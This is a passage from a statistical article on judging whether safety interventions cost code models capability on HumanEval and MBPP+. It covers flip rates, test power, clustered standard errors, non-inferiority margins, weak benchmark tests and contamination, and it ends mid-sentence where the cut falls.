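A test's power is the probability that it detects a loss that is really there. Kübler and colleagues give an approximate formula. For a true loss of δ, tested at the 5% level,

$$\text{power}\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(1.645-\delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{f}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At a flip rate of 10%, this gives:

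| True loss | HumanEval (164) | MBPP+ (378) | Both pooled (542) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11% | 15% | 18% |
| 2 points | 20% | 34% | 43% |
| 3 points | 33% | 58% | 71% |
| 5 points | 65% | 92% | 98% |

If an intervention lowers the true score by three points, a researcher who runs HumanEval alone will miss the loss about two times in three. With 16 flips, the exact test detects the loss about 29% of the time. This is slightly less often than the formula predicts, because with so few flips the test's false-alarm rate can't be set to exactly 5%.

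The power to detect a loss depends heavily on the flip rate. Halving the rate to 5% raises the power for a three-point loss on HumanEval to 53%, and doubling it to 20% lowers the power to 22%. Among the compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the flip rate ranged from 4.5% to 12.6%. An intervention that changes much of a model's coding style could well produce more flips than that, which would make a loss of any given size harder to detect.

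At a 10% flip rate, detecting a one-point loss four times in five would take about 6,200 problems, and they would have to be problems that can flip. Kübler and colleagues show that removing questions on which the models always agree leaves the statistical power unchanged, so adding exercises that every 7-billion-parameter model can solve would not make a benchmark more sensitive. When they ran Llama ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, 5,604 of the 12,032 questions had the same result every time.

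*Eval-Arena*, a website that compares pairs of models problem by problem, gives a rough idea of how large a gap must be to reach significance in practice. Among its HumanEval+ pairs, the smallest gap with a p-value below 0.05 was 6.7 points, but one gap of 9.8 points was not significant at that level. On MBPP+, the smallest significant gap was 4.2 points, and one gap of 5.6 points was not significant. Many of those pairs are unrelated models, which disagree more often than a reference model and its treated copy should, so a safety researcher may be able to detect somewhat smaller drops.

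### What extra samples can and cannot do

When a model samples its programs instead of decoding greedily, luck enters a second time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

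A is the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) on problem x with random draw ε. Data noise comes from the choice of problems, because the model's chance of success varies between problems. Prediction noise comes from the model's answers, because repeated attempts at the same problem can have different results.

In *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) measured the noise from the choice of test functions and from sampling the model's answers. Their benchmark has 800 short Python functions whose inputs or outputs a model has to predict. The choice of functions contributed about 1.5 points of noise and sampling about 0.2. They drew 100 answers per function from most models, so much of the sampling noise had presumably averaged out.

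Those figures describe one model's score. When two models are compared, prediction noise can be larger than data noise. Subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the data noise, because similar models tend to fail the same problems, but it cancels none of the prediction noise, because the two models' draws are independent and their variances add. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model), which is close to the situation after a safety intervention. On a set of 500 real software-repair tasks, the data part of the standard error was only about a sixth of the prediction part. The balance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval's functions, data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

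Drawing several programs per problem is worthwhile because it makes smaller differences detectable. Wang estimates that two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval must differ by 8 points to reach p < 0.05 with one program per problem, but only by 2 to 4 points if researchers average over many programs per problem.

The results have to be averaged within each problem, because the 1,640 programs from sampling ten per HumanEval problem are not independent. At a score of 80%, the simple formula with n = 1,640 gives a standard error of 1.0 point. But if the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest, nine of every ten samples add no information, and the true standard error is 3.1 points. For real models, it falls between these two values.

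Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^{2}}$$

Here c runs over the problems, i over the samples for a problem, s is a sample's result, s̄ is the overall average and N counts all the samples. The deviations of a problem's samples add up when the samples all come out the same way and partly cancel when they differ. If every problem has the same number of samples, it is easier to average each problem's samples first and treat the 164 averages as the data, which gives nearly the same answer. Miller found that clustered errors were three times as large as the naive ones on a reading test in which many questions share a passage.

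To compare two models, an evaluator subtracts their averages on each problem and computes the standard error from the spread of those 164 differences. McNemar's test no longer applies because the results are now fractions, but a permutation test can replace it. This test repeatedly reverses the sign of randomly chosen differences and counts how often the resulting drop is at least as large as the real one.

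Extra samples still can't replace extra problems. With K samples per problem from each model, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

where ω² is the data noise in the difference and the two σ² terms are the models' prediction noise. A larger K shrinks only the second part, whereas a larger n shrinks everything. In Miller's worked example of a benchmark with 198 questions, going from one sample to ten lowers the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Putting an infinite K into the same formula gives 6.6 points, so all the further samples in the world would gain less than one point more.

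Miller does not recommend lowering the temperature to get rid of prediction noise either. On a true-or-false test where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to zero turns each chance into either 0 or 1. This removes the prediction noise but triples the variance from data noise, from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it.

### Reruns, hardware and training seeds

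Greedy decoding should give the same program every time, and on an unchanged setup it often does, but rounding can change the output. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders gives two different answers. The order depends on the type and number of graphics processors and on how many prompts the software handles at once. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token may differ.

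Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding with twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, the scores of two ordinary models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on an easy set of competition programming problems had standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.0 points. Two reasoning models, which write much longer answers, had standard deviations of 1.7 and 2.3 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, all four standard deviations were 0.4 points or less.

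When Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice, the uncompressed Llama flipped on 1.3% of questions. All but three of those 331 flips came from a set of mathematics problems, where the flip rate was 6.6%. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised the overall rate to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Long tasks with many steps flip more often. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks flipped between two runs of the same model at temperature zero. HumanEval programs are short, so their results should flip less often than any of these.

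A mismatch in number format is easier to overlook. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, reproduced its outputs exactly when rerun in BF16, but only 41% of them matched its outputs in FP16, another 16-bit format. A researcher who takes the reference score from an old run or someone else's paper may be measuring the effect of a change in format along with that of the intervention.

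McNemar's test largely allows for sampling and rounding, because they affect each problem more or less separately and produce flips in both directions. It does not allow for the training seed, the random number that sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any added weights. Changing the seed can shift many answers together. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes, all of them smaller than the gap between the lowest and highest of these scores.

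Code scores mostly vary less between training runs. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) repeated its data generation and fine-tuning four times for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.5 points on a coding benchmark. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on code. But *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which had AI agents design the training of a 4-billion-parameter model, reports standard deviations of 1.7 to 6.9 points for its code score. Seed differences may also explain part of the gap of up to 4.3 points on HumanEval+ between Shan and colleagues' two adapted models.

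A seed effect of 1 point adds little to the noise on HumanEval, raising the 2.5 points that come from a 10% flip rate to 2.7. An effect of 4 points would be the main source of noise. Finding out which applies requires training the treated model more than once. Without that, a significant result shows that this particular model got worse, but not that the method usually makes models worse. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to detect their largest difference, 6.3 points, and they could not do that many.

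### Many tests, and the best of many models

Researchers usually test more than one model or use more than one benchmark. If an intervention does no harm, a test at the 5% level still raises a false alarm one time in twenty. With ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

The usual correction for multiple comparisons is a stricter threshold. Holm's method sorts the m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for such tests, to apply Holm's method to the scores of nine models on an exam benchmark with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.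 Chandrahas had no results for individual questions and so could not pair them, which would probably have made the test more sensitive.

Gemma3-4B's loss of eight problems was the worst result among four models. Under Holm's method, its p-value would have to be below 0.0125 for the loss to be significant, so there could be at most 10 flips instead of 18.

Combining the benchmarks into one test is often better for checking whether an intervention did any damage at all. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to do this. One, the pooled test, adds up the losses and gains across benchmarks and treats them as one large set. Suppose a model loses 12 HumanEval problems and gains 7 (p = 0.18), and loses 24 MBPP+ problems and gains 14 (p = 0.07). Neither result is significant alone, but the combined 36 losses and 21 gains give a p-value of about 0.03.

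Pooling works well when the damage is spread evenly across benchmarks, but badly when it is concentrated in a few. One compressed version of Llama had a pooled p-value of 0.21, although it had lost 17 correct answers and gained only 4 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The max-drop test, which compares the largest standardised drop on any benchmark with simulations of the worst drop expected by chance, gave 0.014. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, gave 0.013. Kübler and colleagues suggest flagging a model if any of the three p-values falls below 0.05, although this produces somewhat more false alarms.

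Choosing the best of several treated models can cause the opposite error and hide a loss. If eight versions have the same true ability and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will score 1.4 points above that ability on average. Li and colleagues' 2-point gain for CodeLlama came from the best of eight versions, so selection may explain much of it. The same thing happens when a researcher saves a checkpoint every few hundred training steps and keeps the one with the highest HumanEval score. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another. MBPP makes this easy because it has separate validation problems.

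Corrections for multiple tests reduce the risk of falsely reporting damage. Someone who hopes to report no damage has no reason to apply one, because a stricter threshold makes real losses easier to miss. Even without a correction, a p-value of 0.18 is not evidence that the model kept its abilities.

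## When does an unchanged score show that nothing was lost?

The treated model discussed earlier solves 125 HumanEval problems where its reference solved 130, with 12 problems lost and 7 gained. McNemar's test finds no significant drop, but the 90% interval for the change (the observed −3.0 points ± 1.645 standard errors) runs from −7.4 to +1.3 points. The results are therefore consistent with anything from no loss to a 7-point loss.

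Researchers sometimes treat results like this as evidence that a model kept its capability. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) added a term to an unlearning method's training objective and compared the resulting models with and without it. With the term, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 68 HumanEval problems instead of 74, a fall of 3.7 points. They report the fall but count capability as "preserved" because the fall is only 0.67 standard errors.

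The formula for two independent scores gives a standard error of about 5.5 points for their difference. The 90% interval therefore runs from −12.7 to +5.3 points, so the added term could have reduced the number of problems the model solves by more than a quarter. If the two models disagreed on 10% of the problems, a paired comparison would narrow the interval to between −7.7 and +0.4 points, which is still weak evidence for calling performance "preserved".

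*From Shallow to Deep* (2026), a study of safety fine-tuning, calls HumanEval performance "highly robust" and mentions "only marginal fluctuations". Readers can't tell how large a fluctuation would have to be to count as more than marginal.

If "no significant difference" counts as success, researchers can also improve their chances of success by using fewer problems. At a 10% flip rate, the exact test misses a true loss of 3 points about 70% of the time on the full HumanEval, and would miss it more than 90% of the time on a random 40 of its problems.

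Medical researchers have made the same mistake. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a 2012 review, found that seven of 16 articles had tested for a difference and claimed that the new service was no worse when the result was not significant.

### Testing against a margin

The solution is to reverse the burden of proof. Before running the test, the researcher fixes a margin m, the largest loss that will count as negligible. The starting assumption is then that the treated model has lost at least that much, and the data have to rule this out. In a non-inferiority test at the 5% level, the treated model passes if

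$$d-1.645\times SE>-m$$

where d is the net change and SE its standard error. A model whose true loss is exactly m passes only about one time in twenty.

An equivalence test adds the condition d + 1.645 × SE < m, to rule out a large gain as well. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) describes this pair of tests, known as TOST, as the most common way to assess equivalence between two groups. Passing both tests means that the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. Medical trials mostly report 95% intervals, according to the review *Non-inferiority trials*. That stricter standard would move the lower end of the example's interval from −7.4 to −8.2 points.

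Whether a drop is significant and whether it could exceed the margin are separate questions. Here are four possible HumanEval results, judged against a 7-point margin:

| Lost | Gained | Net change (points) | 90% interval (points) | Significant drop? | Rules out a 7-point loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | −3.0 | −7.4 to +1.3 | no | no |
| 5 | 0 | −3.0 | −5.3 to −0.8 | yes | yes |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | −4.0 to +4.0 | no | yes |
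| 20 | 8 | −7.3 | −12.5 to −2.1 | yes | no |

The model that lost five problems and gained none has almost certainly got worse, but by less than the margin. The model with eight losses and eight gains has the same score as its reference, but its true loss could be as large as 4 points.

The interval formula understates the largest plausible loss when there are very few flips. For five losses and no gains, the formula gives 5.3 points, while an exact calculation gives 6.3. If the two models agree on all 164 problems, the formula gives an interval of zero width. But a model that loses 1.8% of such problems in general would still have a 5% chance of losing none of these 164, so even perfect agreement on HumanEval can't rule out a 1-point loss.

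The non-inferiority test suits most safety interventions because only a drop in score would count against the safer model. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) describes a similar case in medicine, where a new treatment may have other advantages and only has to be effective enough. An equivalence test makes sense when a gain would also be a bad sign. In unlearning, for example, the treated model should match one that never trained on the deleted data, so scoring far above that model would also be a failure.

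Some evaluations are too small to show whether ability was lost, and researchers should be able to report that. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) studied whether compressing a model changes how much ability it loses under steering. They set a 3-point margin in advance and allowed three verdicts: equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin, meaningfully worse if it lies entirely beyond the margin on the harmful side, and inconclusive otherwise. They used about 200 school mathematics problems per condition, with a new sample for each of five runs. All six comparisons on individual models were inconclusive, as they had expected from their power analysis. Pooling three models gave an interval of −2.6 to +0.7 points for 8-bit compression, which lies inside the margin. They treat this result as descriptive because they had planned a larger pool.

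HumanEval has the same difficulty with a 3-point margin. With 16 flips, the interval extends about 4 points to each side, so no result could pass the equivalence test. A result could pass the non-inferiority test, but only if the treated model solved at least two more problems than the reference.

### How many problems does a margin need?

With f the flip rate and n the number of problems, a model with no true change has an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test when

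$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,f}{m^2}$$

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of passing a model whose loss equals the margin, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of passing a model that lost nothing. At a 10% flip rate, a 2-point margin (m = 0.02) needs about 1,550 problems, more than nine times as many as HumanEval has. Halving the margin quadruples the number of problems needed.

Turning the formula round gives the smallest margin that each benchmark can support:

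| Flip rate | HumanEval (164) | MBPP+ (378) | Both pooled (542) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 points | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 10% | 6.1 points | 4.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 20% | 8.7 points | 5.7 points | 4.8 points |

Even HumanEval combined with all 974 MBPP problems would support only a 2.3-point margin at a 10% flip rate. Pooling can also hide a loss on one benchmark. A pooled loss of 3.4 points is 18 problems, and if all 18 came from HumanEval, the HumanEval score would fall by 11 points.

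These figures assume that the intervention had no real effect on the score. If it lowered the score by 1 point, a researcher with a 2-point margin needs about 6,200 problems, because only 1 point of the margin remains. If the treated model is slightly better than the reference, fewer problems are needed.

Averaging several sampled programs per problem can help, because the variance of the per-problem differences then replaces f in the formula. If this variance fell from 0.10 to 0.03, HumanEval alone would support a margin of 3.4 points, the same as the two benchmarks pooled with one program per problem.

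An equivalence test needs more problems than a non-inferiority test, because a model with no true change can fail at either end. Keeping the total risk of failure at 20% limits the risk at each end to 10%, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282. At a 10% flip rate and a 2-point margin, the number of problems needed rises from about 1,550 to about 2,140.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, publishes planning tables for the equivalence test but uses 0.842. This is a mistake. Shieh's formula splits the risk of failure between the two ends when the true difference is zero. At Singh's sample sizes, the chance of passing is

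$$2\,\Phi(0.842)-1\approx 0.60$$

rather than the stated 80%. The tables are correct for a non-inferiority test, so they remain useful for safety interventions. For equivalence, every number in them should be about 39% higher. Singh's typical requirement for a 2-point margin, for example, should be about 2,570 questions instead of 1,855.

### Claims of equivalence without a margin

Singh's main subject is how researchers support claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. Singh collected public question-by-question results for 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The median flip rate was 12.0%, while the median net change was 2.2 points.

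In 145 pairs, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but 128 of these pairs still differed on individual questions. The median flip rate across the 145 pairs was 7.2%. In the most extreme pair, which Singh warns is unusual, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others on a set of 198 geography questions.

Most of these evaluations were too small to show whether the score had changed. In about 71% of the 1,707 pairs, the results neither showed a significant difference nor established equivalence within 2 points. The pairs come from a public leaderboard and one company's releases, so they describe published results rather than the effects of compression in general.

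Singh also compared two compression methods in a controlled experiment. The flip rate was typically 12.7 times the net change. In five of eight comparisons, which method scored higher depended on the random sample of text Singh used to calibrate the compression. Researchers who choose between two safety interventions by their HumanEval scores may face a similar problem.

Singh then audited 17 published claims that compression had done negligible harm, of which 16 met the study's criteria. None of the 16 sources stated a margin in advance or released question-by-question results for the tasks behind its claim, although three released such results for other tasks. Five reported too little for Singh to assess the size of the evaluation.

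Of the other eleven papers, ten used enough questions for a 2-point margin. The exception, with 1,838 questions, was the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ. Singh says it is uncertain whether this was too few, because a low but plausible flip rate would reduce the number required to 1,364. The corrected formula raises that number to about 1,890, so the evaluation was slightly too small even at the low flip rate.

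Most of the compression papers had enough data and lacked only a stated margin. Safety researchers who rely on HumanEval and MBPP+ usually have neither. Singh's audit does not cover safety papers, but at a typical flip rate these benchmarks are too small to rule out a loss of 2 points, the margin the audit uses.

None of the 1,707 pairs uses a code benchmark, and flip rates are hard to guess. The median flip rate was 14.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 4.8% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. Singh notes that the method applies to HumanEval and MBPP, but that researchers have to measure the flip rate on their own models.

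*How code helps different tasks?* (2026) provides one such measurement, though it did not study a safety intervention. For both Qwen3 and Gemma-2, it makes ten comparisons between a further-trained model and its base model on all 164 HumanEval problems. Across the ten comparisons, the trained Qwen3 models lost 154 problems and gained 36, a flip rate of 11.6%. The trained Gemma-2 models lost 85 and gained 129, a flip rate of 13.0%. At those rates HumanEval supports a margin of 6.6 to 7.0 points, so the assumed 10% flip rate may be slightly low.

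### Choosing the margin

Researchers have to judge how much loss is acceptable when they set a margin, because no formula can determine it. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, a guide for drug research, defines the margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference and says that researchers should justify it in advance. It adds that the margin should be smaller than the old drug's proven benefit over a placebo. Otherwise, a new drug that does nothing could pass.

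For a code model, a comparable reference point is the gap between the model and a weaker one that nobody would accept as a replacement. In He and colleagues' SafeCoder study, the reference versions of StarCoder-3B and StarCoder-1B were 10.3 points apart on HumanEval. With a 6-point margin, an intervention could remove more than half of the larger model's advantage and still pass.

How much a lost point matters also depends on the starting score. Li and colleagues' weak version of CodeGen2 lost less than 4 points, but that was more than a third of its working programs. For a model that weak, the margin makes more sense as a share of the reference score, such as a tenth of the problems the reference model solves.

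The acceptable loss also depends on the security gain. A developer might accept a 3-point loss in exchange for far fewer vulnerabilities, but not for a barely measurable improvement. The size of the benchmark should not determine the margin. If a developer can accept only a 2-point loss, a test with a 6-point margin does not show that the loss is acceptable, even if 6 points is the smallest margin that HumanEval can be used to test.

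Researchers in neighbouring fields have justified their margins in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, because this is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and below the usual disagreement between human raters. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, allowed 10 points when comparing models' accuracy on English and Korean puzzles, matching the tolerance they had used to set the puzzles' difficulty. A 10-point margin would be very lenient for a safety intervention. *Non-inferiority trials* found that medical articles almost always reported the margin, but more than half gave no justification for it.

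Researchers who didn't choose a margin before seeing the results can still report the largest loss consistent with the data, as long as they don't present it as a margin chosen in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is wider than any sensible margin. In the HumanEval example, the data exclude losses of more than 7.4 points, which is only weak evidence that nothing was lost.

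Researchers who use both benchmarks must also decide how to combine the results. If the treated model has to pass on each benchmark separately, the risk of wrongly passing it stays at 5% or less, and no correction for multiple tests is needed. If it only has to pass on one, that risk rises.

### What readers need in order to check

The before and after scores alone aren't enough to test a margin. If a paper reports only that a model went from 130 to 125 problems, anywhere from 5 to 73 problems could have flipped, and the lower end of the 90% interval for the change could be anywhere from about −5 to −12 percentage points. Reporting the numbers of problems lost and gained removes this uncertainty and takes one line. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) publishes these counts for 16 pairs of models so that readers can recompute its tests without rerunning the code.

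An interval for the paired difference also lets readers apply their own margin. *Think Before You Code* (2026), a study of prompts that make generated code safer, releases 95% intervals for all its paired differences in pass@1. Some of these differences are not significant, and their intervals show how large a loss is still consistent with each result.

The most useful release is a file with one row per problem, giving its identifier and each model's result, or the number of passes if there were several samples. For HumanEval and MBPP+ this comes to 542 rows. With this file, readers can pool the benchmarks, try another margin or see which problems the model no longer solves. If it also includes the generated programs, they can regrade the answers. In one of Singh's tests, a different rule for extracting answers raised a model's score on school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6% without changing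 any of its output.

Singh proposes a reporting standard with five parts: state the margin in advance, run the paired test against it, report the flip rate beside the net change, compare the number of problems used with the number required, and release the result for every problem. For the example with 12 losses and 7 gains, and a 3-point margin set beforehand, a report might read:

> The treated model lost 12 of 164 problems and gained 7, a flip rate of 11.6% and a net change of −3.0 points (90% interval −7.4 to +1.3). Our margin was 3 points, and testing against it at this flip rate would take about 800 problems. The test does not establish non-inferiority. Results for each problem are in the attached file.

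A passing result should still be reported with its limits. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to judge what they can do, then tested whether this changed which questions they could answer. With about 500 to 700 questions in each comparison, it could only rule out an excess of flips larger than about 2 to 3 percentage points. It therefore concludes that the training preserved the models' abilities "within the resolution of this evaluation".

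## Do the scores measure coding ability, or test quality, memory and format?

A non-inferiority test uses pass and fail results as recorded, but these don't always reflect coding ability. A wrong program can pass weak tests, a model can recall an answer instead of working it out, and correct code can fail because of the text around it. These faults distort rankings of models by making some scores too high or too low. In a before-and-after comparison, an error that adds the same number of points to both scores cancels out. The comparison is inaccurate if the intervention changes the size of the error, or if the fault prevents a benchmark problem from revealing a loss of coding ability.

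### Weak and wrong tests

When Liu and colleagues regraded programs from 26 models with the HumanEval+ tests, almost every score fell. With greedy decoding, the largest fall was 23.1% of a model's original score. Even models with similar original scores lost different amounts. The extra tests overturned 16 of 120 passes for ChatGPT, but only 7 of 117 for Phind-CodeLlama, an open model.

An intervention could also change the number of these false passes, and the original tests would not detect the change. Suppose the task is to find the largest gap between neighbouring numbers in a list. The reference model's program returns 0 if the list has fewer than two numbers. The treated model omits this check, so its program crashes on an empty list. If the original tests use only longer lists, both programs pass.

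Suppose this happens on several problems. The reference model passes 130 HumanEval problems, 115 with fully correct programs and 15 with programs that fail on some valid input. The treated model passes the same 130, but only 107 of its programs are fully correct. Its HumanEval score is the same as the reference model's, but its HumanEval+ score is lower by 8 problems, or 4.9 percentage points, if the HumanEval+ tests find every error.

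Security training makes such changes more likely, because much of it concerns how code handles unusual input. Even HumanEval+ tests only part of that handling. For 83 of the 164 problems, Liu and colleagues wrote rules about which inputs are valid and discarded test inputs that broke them. For example, if a rule requires a number to be positive, a program that safely rejects negative numbers and one that crashes on them get the same score.

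Some of the benchmarks' own answers are wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 (11%) of the HumanEval reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases and three were too slow. The solution to problem 124, which checks whether a date is valid, lacks a pair of brackets and so rejects 31 December 1999, a mistake that none of the original tests exposed. *MHPP* (2024), which reviews both benchmarks by hand, traced 18.82% of the errors it found on MBPP to the quality of the test items.

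If a test requires the wrong output, correct programs from both models fail it. This lowers every score in a ranking, but in a before-and-after comparison it mainly shrinks the benchmark, because that problem can no longer reveal a loss. A vaguely worded problem can distort the comparison more, because the treated model may solve a different interpretation of it than the reference model does and fail without having become worse at coding.

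Researchers can catch false passes by grading the same programs with both the original and the extended tests. If the gap between the HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores widens after the intervention, the treated model is writing more programs that work only on simple inputs. A reduced version of HumanEval+ with about 16 tests per problem gives nearly the same scores as the full one (78.0% against 76.2% for GPT-4). But Liu and colleagues chose many of its tests because those tests had caught other models' mistakes, so the full set is safer for a treated model, which may make new kinds of mistakes.

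### Memorised problems

Both benchmarks have been public since 2021, and models train on much of the public internet. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) searched two training collections, The Pile and The Stack, for the benchmarks' reference solutions. It counted a solution as seen if the text matched exactly or if a plagiarism detector found the same structure under different names. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub for the HumanEval prompts and found each one at least 43 times.

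Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for examples that set the same task as a benchmark problem in different words or code. They found at least one such duplicate for every MBPP problem. Developers try to filter benchmark problems out of training data, but together the standard filters tested in the paper removed only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

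| Source | Where it looked | What counted | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | The Pile | identical solution | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Stack | identical solution | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| *MHPP* | a leakage-detection tool | flagged by the tool | not given | 65.4% |
| Matton and colleagues | GitHub | prompt found | 100% | not given |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Olmo 3's training data | same task, reworded | not given | 100% |

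The percentages differ so much mainly because the definitions differ. Even an identical solution may not come from a leaked benchmark, because many of the answers are only a line or two long. For example, one MBPP solution that tests whether all items in a list are different matched a function someone had written to check a graph.

Models do much better on problems whose solutions they have seen. Based on figures from Riddell and colleagues, StarCoderBase-15.5B solved about 20 of the 31 HumanEval problems with solutions in The Stack, its training collection, but only 30 of the other 133. It seems unlikely that the MBPP problems StarCoderBase had seen are simply easier, because models trained on another collection, The Pile, generally did worse on them than on the rest. The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because The Stack and The Pile contain many of the same solutions.

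Memory could distort a before-and-after comparison in either direction. Suppose StarCoderBase recalled all 20 of those solutions, and an intervention removed a fifth of its reasoning ability but left its memory intact. It would lose 6 of the 30 problems it had solved by reasoning, and its score would fall by 3.7 points. If it had solved all 50 by reasoning, it would lose 10, and its score would fall by 6.1 points. If an intervention instead erased the recalled text and left reasoning intact, the score could fall by up to 12.2 points, although the model would probably work out some of the 20 answers for itself. Code unlearning is the intervention most likely to have this second effect, because it targets memorised code.

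There is more evidence that memorised answers survive later training than that they disappear. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the MBPP test problems in the first 2 billion. By the end of the run, these contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean ones. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on clean data, and the contaminated models moved more than 2 points ahead on MBPP. They had not leaked HumanEval, and the advantage did not extend to it after ordinary fine-tuning, though part of the advantage did after reinforcement learning.

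The gaps are small. For scores near 50% on a 500-problem test, the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points. But the same pattern appeared in both model families and on a mathematics benchmark, so chance is a less likely explanation. If the pattern also holds for safety training, fine-tuning could make a model produce memorized answers it had stopped giving, which could raise its score enough to offset a real loss of coding ability.

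The training data for an intervention can also contain near-copies of the benchmarks, especially if researchers mix in ordinary coding examples to preserve the model's ability. When Matton and colleagues added evol-instruct, a popular synthetic data set, to the fine-tuning data for one of Cohere's models, the HumanEval score rose by 9% and the MBPP score by 2%, but the score on 161 newly written problems did not change.

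HumanEval and MBPP scores can agree even when training on similar problems has inflated both. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the MBPP problems, its score on the other half rose by 7.2 points. Its score on HumanEval, which was meant to be the control, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Some of this may be real improvement at writing short Python functions. But if a safety intervention's training data included reworded benchmark problems, the resulting gains could hide damage to the model's other coding skills on both benchmarks.

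One remedy is to test on new problems, such as LBPP, a set of 161 that Matton and colleagues wrote in the style of HumanEval but made harder. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct solved 39% of HumanEval and 14% of LBPP. That 14% is only about 23 problems, which leaves little room to measure a decline. LBPP has also been public since 2024, and Matton and colleagues expected it to leak into training data too.

Researchers can instead rewrite the old problems. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changed one piece of logic in the solution to each of the 378 MBPP+ problems and generated a new description to match. Each new problem looks like the original, but the original solution is now wrong. Human reviewers judged 91% of the rewrites to be about as difficult as the originals.

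One index of memorization uses rewritten versions of benchmark problems. It multiplies the similarity between a model's answers to the rewritten problems and the original solutions by the share of its score that the model loses on the rewrites. The index ranges from 0 to 1, and was 0.037 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on MBPP+. This low value suggests that models of this size mostly adapt when an MBPP+ problem changes. On BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning raised both the score and the index. A researcher could run the original and rewritten MBPP+ problems before and after a safety intervention. If the score stayed the same on the originals but fell on the rewrites, memory would be a likely explanation.

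### Problems that are too easy

A model that solves nearly everything has plenty of problems to lose, so a ceiling might seem harmless in a test for losses. The difficulty is that the model solves easy problems with ability to spare. A simple model of testing makes this precise. Let a be the model's ability and d the difficulty of a problem, and let the chance of solving it be

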